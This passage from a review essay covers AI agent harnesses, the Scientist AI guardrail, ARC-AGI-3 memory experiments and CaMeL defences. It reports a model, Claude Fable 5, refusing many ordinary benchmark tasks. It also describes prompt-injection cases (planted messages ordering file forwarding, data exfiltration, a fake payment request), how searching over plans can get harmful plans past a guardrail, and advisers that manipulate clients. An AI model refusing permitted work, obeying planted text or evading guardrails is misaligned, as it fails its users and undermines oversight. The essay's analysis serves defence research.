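The review bases its explanation on Donald Norman's research on cognitive artefacts, objects that help people think. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling every item with the easier one of recognising items on a page, but it doesn't improve the shopper's memory. An agent's stored memory works similarly. Written skills let the model assemble a procedure from tested parts instead of improvising, and protocols give it a fixed format for dealing with tools and other agents.

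In one of the review's examples, an agent has to add a feature to a large code repository, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal for other programmers to review. Without outside structures, everything the model needs has to fit in a fragile prompt: the layout of the code, the project's conventions, the progress so far and the details of each tool. With these structures, stored memory supplies the project's background, skill documents set out its conventions and usual workflow, and tool interfaces enforce the correct format for requests. The harness puts the steps in order, checks the outputs and deals with failures. This makes the model's task easier, even if the model itself is unchanged.

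People can also read the skill documents, just as they can read the saved skills in *Continual Harness*. If the agent misnames a file, a programmer can find out whether the naming rule was missing, wrong or ignored.

The repository example is an illustration, not an experiment. The claim about the largest gains is a judgement about the field, and it doesn't compare those gains with what developers would have achieved by putting the same effort into training. *Harness-Zero* improved performance by moving work in the opposite direction, though both moves can help at different stages of the cycle McAteer describes.

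Inspection also gets harder as the outside structures interact. The review notes that memory and skills compete for space in the model's limited input, and that records of past work become memories that influence which skills the agent uses next. A programmer could read every document and still not foresee which ones the model will have in its input at a crucial moment. But the review treats the line between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance, and in its examples the more reliable design often leaves more of the system readable.

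### A predictor without goals

Drexler's approach leaves open what happens inside the most capable components. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to remove goals from those components. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that explains the world and estimates probabilities without trying to change anything. Its world model generates theories that could account for the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions.

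The method is Bayesian, which means that it weighs each theory by how plausible the data make it. If $D$ is the data, $T$ a theory, $X$ the circumstances and $Y$ the event in question, then

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D).$$

Suppose engineers have two theories of why some batteries overheat. One has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 90% chance that the next battery will overheat. The other has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 20% chance. The overall chance of overheating is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$, or 69%. Real questions involve far too many theories to add up, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training might miss a good theory or get its details slightly wrong.

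An ordinary language model learns what people write, which may be false. Scientist AI would treat the truth of a statement as only one possible reason someone wrote it, alongside others such as the writer's intentions. Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes marking verified facts and people's claims differently in the training data, so that users can ask what is true instead of what a person would say. He expects such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

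Scientists could use the system to compare theories and choose experiments, and AI researchers could use it to design more capable systems. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit people have set. The guardrail should allow for uncertainty in its estimate. With a limit of 1%, it would block an action with an estimated risk of 0.6% if the true risk could plausibly be 1.5%.

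A guardrail would keep a boundary of authority around an agent even if the agent's planning, memory and tool use had all merged into one network. It could also catch harms that no written rule mentions. But people would still have to define harm, and Bengio and colleagues compare safety instructions to laws, which are very hard to write without loopholes.

Developers also have to ensure that the predictor doesn't develop goals by accident. One safeguard is a training objective that doesn't depend on how the predictor's answers affect the world. If developers rewarded it for accuracy over many years, it could score better by making the world more predictable. In his talk, Bengio adds that predictors with agency are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by chance. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because networks that predict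 anything well are also a tiny fraction of all possible networks, and training finds them. The risk depends on whether training favours agency, which the fixed objective addresses more directly than the argument from rarity does.

The most recent work makes the case mathematically. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a framework in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, presents it as a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). A formal argument can establish that a predictor is safe if it meets certain conditions, but researchers would need experiments to find out how closely a large network trained on real data meets them.

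### Influence through answers

A system that only gives advice still affects the world through the people who follow it. Drexler argues that whether this leads to manipulation depends on what developers optimise. Let $p(m)$ be the probability that a client follows advice $m$, and $V(m)$ the value of the result if the client does, with ignored advice having a value of zero. An adviser optimised for results picks the advice with the highest $p(m)V(m)$, so it can gain by being more persuasive. Drexler proposes that developers optimise $V(m)$ alone.

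For example, a frank plan might be worth 10 if followed and have a 50% chance of acceptance, while a flattering one is worth 8 and has a 90% chance. The adviser optimised for results picks the flattering plan because its expected value is 7.2 rather than 5, whereas Drexler's adviser compares only what the plans are worth if followed, and so picks the frank one.

Developers would have to measure $V$ carefully. If they scored a medical adviser on how well patients did after accepting surgery, it could improve its score by wording the advice so that the sickest patients refused. Scoring the expected benefit to every patient, including those who refuse, avoids this. Drexler sees a larger problem in the market, because customers may prefer appealing advice and companies competing for them may supply it. Manipulative advisers could then outcompete harmless ones, even if harmless ones are feasible.

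Predictions can influence what people do even when they aren't meant to persuade. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it forecasts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money in, and the bank survives. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives.

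Bengio and colleagues propose asking the predictor what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. The predictor then no longer has to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, but it answers a slightly different question. A regulator who publishes the forecast about the bank needs to know what will happen after depositors read it. A second copy of the predictor could also withhold any answer likely to influence events improperly, such as a forecast that would sway an election.

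### Putting the predictor in a loop

A few lines of ordinary code can turn a goal-free predictor into an agent. The code lists the possible actions, asks the predictor how likely each is to achieve some goal, carries out the best one and repeats. With a guardrail, the choice at each step is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(G \mid a, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(H \mid a, x) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the situation, $G$ the goal, $H$ harm and $\varepsilon$ the highest acceptable risk. Anyone who can run the predictor freely can leave out the condition on harm. Keeping goals out of the network therefore doesn't prevent misuse, and developers would also have to control access to it.

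Bengio now says, in his 2026 interview with Wiblin, that the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. In the simple loop above, at least, the whole system is an agent and still has a clear control boundary, because the goal, the definition of harm and the limit on risk are all in code that people can read and change. If a loop like this could match a merged system at difficult, open-ended work, the argument that agency requires merging would fail.

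However, searching for the best action can favor harmful plans that the predictor has wrongly judged safe. Suppose the code considers a million plans, of which 100,000 are harmful, and the guardrail wrongly passes one in 10,000 of the harmful ones, leaving ten. If these plans achieve the goal by shortcuts that safe plans avoid, one of them may score highest, and the code will then choose it. A guardrail that blocks 99.99% of harmful plans could therefore still fail on the one that the agent carries out.

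Bengio and colleagues propose spending more computation on doubtful cases and rejecting requests that appear to exploit a gap in the predictor's knowledge. Both would help, but the guardrail has to improve at least as fast as the search for plans that get past it. Wiblin reports a related doubt from critics, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because leading AI systems are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match. A guardrail might not need to equal an agent at every task, since checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, but it would still have to understand the agent's plans well enough to recognise the harmful ones.

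## Does higher performance depend on removing the boundary?

Those who expect models to merge with their tools and those who would keep them apart disagree partly about something researchers can measure. They can hold a model fixed, change the harness around it and see how much the score changes. *MedicalHarness* (2026), an evaluation of agents on medical tasks, describes this comparison formally. At step $t$ the harness has a state $s_t$, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. The harness builds the model's input $c_t$ from that state, and the model $m$ picks an action $a_t$:

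$$\Pr(a_t = a) = \pi_m(a \mid c_t), \qquad \text{where } c_t = C_h(s_t).$$

Here $C_h$ is the harness's procedure for building the input $c_t$, and $\pi_m$ gives the probability of each response from the model. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together, and the model can use its past only to the extent that $C_h$ includes it in $c_t$. On one benchmark, a different way of handling the past raised the same model's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

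### Games without instructions

The benchmark is ARC-AGI-3, whose public games *Continual Harness* also used. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, infer the goal, learn how the objects behave and plan a series of moves. The games avoid language and specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

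The score measures efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A system's credit for completing a level depends on how its number of actions compares with that median, and later levels count for more. A system or a person can therefore finish a game and still score far below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

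Memory matters a great deal here. If a player discovers on the first level that stepping on a blue tile opens a gate, but forgets this by the fourth, they must use moves to rediscover it.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. It sends back a text record of the model's observations and visible replies, but not its private reasoning from earlier turns. It also prompts the model to include in its replies any information it will need later. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns.

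The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's supplier. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning between requests in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and it compacts long histories instead of dropping the oldest turns.

ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in both. It used the games in its Semi-Private set, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the suppliers' servers. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it replies.

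| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

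The Provider Adapter performed better and cost less at every setting. Across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that both harnesses solved, on public and Semi-Private games, its runs were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

The bottom row is the most informative. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a technology news report, notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. If that setting turns private reasoning off, the adapter had little of it to preserve, and most of the 61-point gain in that row must come from something else, presumably compaction. But ARC Prize doesn't report how much private reasoning Astra did at each setting. OpenAI's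 compaction can also produce an encrypted item, as it does in Codex, so opaque state may still have contributed to the gain.

In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps when it couldn't reason privately, it reasoned more in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. ARC Prize didn't test that explanation.

### Which scores tripled

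OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its engineers noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the harness dropped the oldest turns, Sol lost some of the moves too. OpenAI ran the games through its own programming interface and changed two settings to keep the reasoning and compact long histories.

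The three scores cited for Sol come from two sets of games. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings. The second score is the tripling in OpenAI's title, and it took one-sixth as many output tokens. The 7.8% that OpenAI also mentions is the leaderboard score. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the leaderboard uses the Semi-Private set, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* labels the corresponding score for GPT-5.5, an older model, as Semi-Private. Comparing 7.8% with 38.3% would suggest a nearly fivefold gain, but the two scores differ in both harness and games.

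There is also no simple way to convert scores between the sets. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder and expects systems to score higher on the Semi-Private ones, but Sol scored higher on the public games.

The same kind of mismatch appeared when Astra came out. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote that Astra used a different harness. TNW, which had repeated the comparison, later pointed out that the like-for-like figures, both with the Standard harness, are 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement.

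### How ARC Prize changed its reporting

ARC Prize initially defended its single harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute was partly about whether that harness was neutral, or whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

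François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, answered that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for the test. He acknowledged that using different settings for different suppliers could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs. The Decoder took his answer as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

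ARC Prize now reports results for both conditions and treats them as measuring different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare when each has to decide what to put in its notes. ARC Prize still thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory its provider designed for it.

ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026, gives summary scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but doesn't state the harness in each row. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* confirms that a score may come from either harness. Comparing Fable 5.2's score with the 30.16% listed for Claude Opus 5 in July may therefore mean comparing two harnesses as well as two models.

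### Persistence and opacity

The Provider Adapter hides the agent's state from people and also changes how much of the past the model can use, so the Astra result does not show that hiding state makes an agent more capable.

Persistence is how much information from earlier steps reaches the model later. Opacity means that outsiders can't read the information. A plain-English notebook that an agent keeps for a year is persistent and readable, while private reasoning that a harness discards after each move is opaque and doesn't persist. The Standard harness keeps visible notes but loses old turns and all the private reasoning. The Provider Adapter retains the reasoning, summarises the old turns, and stores at least some of the result in a form outsiders can't read. We can't determine how much each change contributed by comparing the two.

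In the formal description of a harness, the model's action depends on its input $c_t$, not on whether an auditor can also read $c_t$. If the opaque state is ordinary text that the supplier encrypts, giving an auditor the key would not change the model's input, so the score would stay the same. This kind of opacity is a commercial or legal choice. The supplier might have good reasons for it, such as preventing rivals from copying the reasoning, but it does not improve performance during the task.

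Opacity could improve performance only if the useful state can't be put into words, or if doing so is too inefficient. Such a state could be a long list of numbers taken directly from the network's internal activity. Sainburg and Weinreb's symbol bottleneck is a reason to think such a list might hold more information than any summary in words.

Readability is also a matter of degree. In the Standard harness, Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. Anyone can follow the entry that gives a position and continues "empty, facing west", but "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" makes sense only to a reader who knows that the numbers refer to coloured mechanisms on the board. ARC Prize admired these notes for their precision, and a patient person could decode them. But a model could write visible notes that nobody understands, and those would help an auditor little more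 than an encrypted file would.

### Taking the gap apart

*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) comes closest to separating the changes. Its first experiment used an artificial task in which an agent learns a fact, goes through some routine steps and then needs the fact to choose among ten options. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, chose correctly in all 200 episodes when the harness kept the full history. When the harness kept only recent turns, Luna still chose correctly in all 200 if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 if it couldn't, about what guessing would produce. With the same shortened history, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up and in none when it couldn't.

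Forgetting is therefore harmless in some kinds of work and seriously harmful in others. An agent repairing auth.ts can reopen the file if it forgets the code, but an agent that has worked out a game's rules from a dozen failed moves can't look them up unless it or the harness saved them.

Inviting Luna to take notes raised its success on the facts it couldn't look up again from 7.5% to 28.5%. The notes contained the right fact in only 21.5% of episodes, but Luna used it whenever they did, so its weakness was in choosing what to write down. A harness can avoid that problem by keeping everything in a readable log, though the model then has to search it.

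Lencevicius then divided the ARC-AGI-3 gap into steps by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games with the two official harnesses and two intermediate versions. The table gives the mean score for each harness.

| Harness | Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summary with notes | Summarised in text | Yes | No | 63.1 |
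| Summary without notes | Summarised in text | No | No | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised in text | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Replacing old turns with a summary, while still inviting the model to take notes, closed 86% of the gap between the official harnesses without sending back any of the model's earlier reasoning. On these games, at least, memory that people can read was enough to get most of the adapter's advantage.

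The remaining difference of 8.8 points is too uncertain to attribute to the retained reasoning. About eight of those points come from one game, where the run with summaries and notes ended in an error after the model returned several unusable replies in a row. Each harness had only one counted run per game. When Lencevicius ran the Standard harness twice on another game, it scored 58 and 18, a difference large enough to change a four-game average by ten points.

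Retained reasoning may still matter when there are no notes. Adding it to the version without notes raised the mean from 36.3 to 71.8. But Lencevicius replaced one run in that version after seeing how it had ended, and if the earlier run counts instead, the 36.3 becomes 49.7. He also chose the four games because the official harnesses were already known to differ widely on them, and he never tested notes and retained reasoning together. The two could be substitutes, in which case a model that writes good notes would gain little from keeping its earlier reasoning.

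His artificial task also suggests why the Standard harness cost more to run. With the shortened history, Luna used 10% to 16% fewer tokens than with the full one but cost about three to four times as much. Suppliers charge less for input they have recently processed, but dropping the oldest turns changes the start of the input, so much of it no longer qualifies for the discount. If the same thing happened in Astra's runs, part of the adapter's saving came from the caching discount, not from better reasoning.

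### A near-perfect score with readable files

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score close to Astra's best using Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's own test. Strands Agents supplies an open-source kit for building agents, so this is a vendor's account of its own product.

People could read the agent's memory. The harness wrote the current board to one text file and added every board to another, which became a full history of the game. Opus 5 searched that history, wrote and ran scripts to test its ideas (734 scripts over 25 games), and put its next moves in another file for the harness to check and carry out. The published code starts a new agent for each new set of moves, so anything carried over from one set to the next is in files and prompts that a person can open.

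The comparison with 30.16% is loose. The number of games matches the public set, while ARC Prize's figure comes from the leaderboard. Opus 5 could also run code, which ARC Prize doesn't allow by default, and a program that searches thousands of possible moves is a large advantage in a puzzle game. The harness builds on PRO-LONG, a research system designed around the benchmark, so Chollet's rule against custom harnesses might exclude it. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, and it describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

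Because of these differences, no one can tell how much the readable log contributed. The differences matter less to the claim that high performance requires removing the boundary. If Strands' report is accurate, a system solved nearly all of these games about as efficiently as people without carrying opaque state from one plan to the next, so that level of performance on these games doesn't require carrying such state.

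OpenAI also announced with Astra that its own agent, Codex, can keep notes when its context window fills and search earlier parts of the conversation, because repeated compaction loses details such as why a fix failed. OpenAI doesn't say whether programmers can read the notes, but a searchable record of messages and test results is closer to Strands' log than to a single encrypted summary.

### Smaller differences in programming and office work

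Few harness comparisons show a jump as large as the one on ARC-AGI-3. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) compared two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so a customer who chose a harness by pass rate alone could end up with a bill many times larger. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way with both models. OpenCode, for instance, often ran out of time in idle loops.

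In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of seven harnesses and ten models on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting documents. For nine of the models, the mean score differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that scored 65.1 in one harness and 25.9 in another, partly because it had trouble using its tools. Higher spending didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot harness cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw but completed fewer tasks in full.

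How each harness shortened the history probably made little difference on the Harness-Bench tasks, because shortening was seldom needed. It began only when the model's input passed 200,000 tokens, and the average run produced a record of about 22,000. Harness-Bench also ran each combination of model, harness and task only once, so small differences between particular pairs of model and harness mean little.

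In Harness-Bench, the scores of models with higher averages varied less from one harness to another, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across the ten models. This counts against the idea that an unsuitable harness hurts stronger models more. The pattern is weaker for the share of tasks completed in full, which still varied by nine points for Sol, the model with the highest average. Astra, a stronger model than any of the ten, lost more than a third of its score when it moved to the Standard harness. Greater capability seems to help a model use awkward tools, but it can't restore information that the harness has deleted.

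Other comparisons suggest that no harness is best for every model. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found neither harness consistently better. In the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 results collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with one harness and 49.6% with another, though different teams submitted those runs. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an analysis in which the model mattered more than the harness, and a simple harness maintained accuracy at lower cost.

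### Which boundary the results concern

All of this is strong evidence about the capability boundary. Astra scored 99.9% with one memory method and 62.7% with another, so each score describes the model and its memory method together.

The results give less support to the view that control has to move into the model. In the Standard harness, Astra had to decide what to save, and lost whatever it left out. The Provider Adapter saved Astra's reasoning automatically and compacted the history when it grew too long. The score went up when software outside the model took over part of this work. Astra still supplied the reasoning that was saved, so this is only a modest shift away from merging the model with its tools.

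Astra had the same authority in both harnesses. The games allowed the same moves, and neither harness gave Astra a code interpreter. None of these experiments examined the self-model boundary.

Astra's lower score, 62.7% with visible notes, is still above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. The two figures come from different sets of games, so the margin is uncertain, and the games are a narrow test. But an agent whose only memory between turns was readable text may already have exceeded the average person on them, which would mean that removing the boundary isn't strictly necessary for doing so.

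### An experiment on readability alone

To find out whether opacity itself helps, researchers would have to give an agent equally good memory in two forms. The readable form would consist entirely of plain text. The opaque form would carry the same kinds of information, including earlier reasoning, as internal numbers that people can't interpret. The model, the games, the permitted moves and the point at which the harness shortens the history would all stay the same. If $R$ is the average score, the adapter's total gain then splits into two parts:

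$$R_{opaque} - R_{standard} = (R_{readable} - R_{standard}) + (R_{opaque} - R_{readable}).$$

The first bracket is the gain from persistence, and the second is the gain from opacity. Based on Lencevicius's figures, these gains would be 53.8 and 8.8 points, but his harnesses differed in more than readability, and the Gemini summaries were text in both harnesses.

Making the memories equally good is the hardest part. Giving both versions the same number of tokens wouldn't ensure it, because a list of internal numbers may hold more information than a paragraph of the same length. Researchers could stop each run at intervals and quiz the model on what had happened, such as which tile opened the gate two levels ago, then adjust the size of each memory until both versions remembered equally well. If the opaque version still played better, it would be getting something from its memory that the questions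 had missed.

They would also have to check that others can understand the readable memory. One way is to hand the notes to a person or a different model partway through a game and see whether they can explain the plan and continue it. Another is to have someone paraphrase the notes before the original model gets them back. If the model then plays worse, it may have been relying on something in the wording that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, a paper that argues for auditable agent memory, also calls for benchmarks to assess the quality of memory as well as final success.

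Training could bias the result. OpenAI says it trains its models with retained private reasoning and compaction, so they may do badly with plain notes simply because they have had less practice with them. Ye and colleagues' work on *Harness-Zero* gives some reason to expect this, since skills learned in one harness may not transfer well to another. A fair experiment would train one copy of the model with readable memory and another with opaque memory for the same length of time, then compare them. Training both copies would be expensive, and probably only a large AI company could do it with a leading model.

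The test would also need many more runs than anyone has done so far. The two Standard runs that scored 58 and 18 suggest a standard deviation of about 28 points for a single game, though two runs are too few for a reliable estimate. With that much variation, ten runs of each version on each of 25 games would measure the average difference to within about five points, at 95% confidence. The test also couldn't use Astra on ARC-AGI-3, because Astra already scores above 96% with every setting of the adapter, so a better memory could hardly raise its score. Researchers would need a weaker model or longer, harder tasks.

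If the readable version scored within a few points of the opaque one, a company could no longer cite performance as a reason for keeping its agent's memory unreadable. If the opaque version scored clearly higher, and its lead grew as models got stronger or tasks got longer, that would be the best evidence yet that higher performance depends on removing the boundary. That evidence would cover only how an agent stores its memory, not the limits on what the agent may do.

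## What does an enforced boundary cost?

Researchers have begun to measure the drawbacks of limiting an agent's actions, mostly in work on defences against prompt injection. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and describes five boundaries in an agent system. Under its definition, the boundary between an agent and its tools holds when the tools extend what the agent can do without taking over how it decides. For example, a web page found in a search may give the agent a reason to change its next step, but the page shouldn't be able to choose that step.

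Jing and colleagues give each interface $i$ a contract, $\Gamma_i = (T_i, A_i, C_i, S_i)$, which sets how much trust, authority, capability and stored state may pass through it. Information can cross the boundary without violating the contract. For example, the output of `npm test` may enter the model's input as a report on the tests, but giving that output the authority to have files deleted would violate the contract.

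Many agents don't enforce such a boundary. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between tools in the agents it studied. A developer who wants the boundary has to add it, and can then compare the agent's performance before and after.

### One request through CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). In CaMeL, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it.

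Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm". The privileged model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the channel. It writes a program with three steps:

1. Read the messages in the channel and store them as `messages`.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from `messages` and store it as `email`.
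3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to `email`.

The interpreter carries out the first step and labels the messages as untrusted. In the second step, the quarantined model reads them and has to return an email address. The interpreter stores the address with a label recording its origin. Before the third step, the interpreter runs a security policy, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the action.

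Suppose an attacker has posted a message in the channel telling AI systems to forward the company's files. The message may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return a value, and the program has no step that forwards files. The attacker could still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. Separating the two models doesn't prevent that, so CaMeL also needs policies. One sample policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids direct messages to any recipient whose address comes from an untrusted source. It would block a direct message to the attacker, but it would also block the one to Bob when there is no attack, because his real address comes from the same channel.

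In CaMeL, the trained model still does the planning, so people don't have to write the plan. The software around the model doesn't let text from tools add steps to the plan, and it blocks some steps from running. CaMeL therefore enforces a limit on authority and keeps part of the control boundary outside the model.

### The cost of planning without looking

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models with and without CaMeL. They turned off its policies, so their results measure only the effect of separating the planner from the data. They used two sets of tasks. The first came from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, along with planted attacks. Dividing the tools for these tasks among several specialised agents under an orchestrating agent changed average success without CaMeL by less than one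 point. The second set, AssetOpsBench, consists of work with data on industrial equipment.

They also found that protecting each agent separately left a gap. In one test, an orchestrating agent fetched information about job applicants from a database and pasted a summary into its request to an agent that sends messages. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so when its planner read an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database, it added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap with multi-CaMeL, which makes agents pass such data in a separate field that the receiving planner can't read.

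| Model | AgentDojo tasks: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
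| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of six to ten points, so the small differences mean little. But the losses from CaMeL are often much larger. With CaMeL, GPT-4.1 went from completing most of the AgentDojo tasks to completing a quarter of them.

Fable 5 refused many of the AgentDojo tasks, perhaps because they look like security tests. On the 45 tasks without refusals, Peters-Gill and colleagues report that multi-CaMeL lowered its success rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%. That drop probably understates the loss in performance. Across all 97 tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced the number of successes from 67 to 51, and 13 of the 16 lost successes were outside the 45. If CaMeL makes the model more likely to refuse, the extra refusals should count as part of the loss.

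In return, the average rate of successful attacks fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and to zero with multi-CaMeL. No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so on this test the model lost performance for no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 doesn't need protection, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested.

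### Tasks that become impossible

Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures to fixing the plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can read a result and then call another tool if it needs one. CaMeL can follow only the paths that its planner wrote in advance. Repairing auth.ts would therefore be awkward, because the agent can identify the faulty file only after seeing the tests fail. The plan may also continue when it should stop. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the dates requested and returned data for nearby dates, and the program above it continued as if the dates matched.

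A better planner can avoid many of these failures by anticipating more cases, but it can't complete a task that the policy forbids. In some of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and make a payment based on its contents. A rule that untrusted text must never determine a payment makes that request impossible to fulfill, because the user has asked the agent to follow untrusted text.

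The policies account for a large share of the lost performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each. Turning the policies on lowered its success rate from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. Both models fell to the same figure, which suggests that the policies set the limit, though 16 tasks are too few to be sure. The comparison leaves out any performance CaMeL had already lost by separating the planner from the data.

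Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for TypeGuard, a system that enforces comparable policies through a programming language's type checks. TypeGuard succeeded on 15 of 21 messaging tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Its developers explain that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

One remedy is to allow exceptions and make them visible. Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI that can mark a particular use of untrusted data as acceptable, which they call endorsement. It must do this while writing its program, before it reads anything from outside. RANDORI also tries its program on simulated tools first, so that it can correct the program without exposing the planner to real data. With its rules always on, it succeeded in 64.6% to 75% of runs, depending on the model. For the two models also tested without endorsement, the success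 rate fell by 10 to 12.5 percentage points when endorsement was removed.

Attacks on RANDORI succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent had endorsed this flow of data because the task required it. The source of the text doesn't distinguish the real bill from the false one, so someone or something has to judge whether the payment makes sense.

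### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

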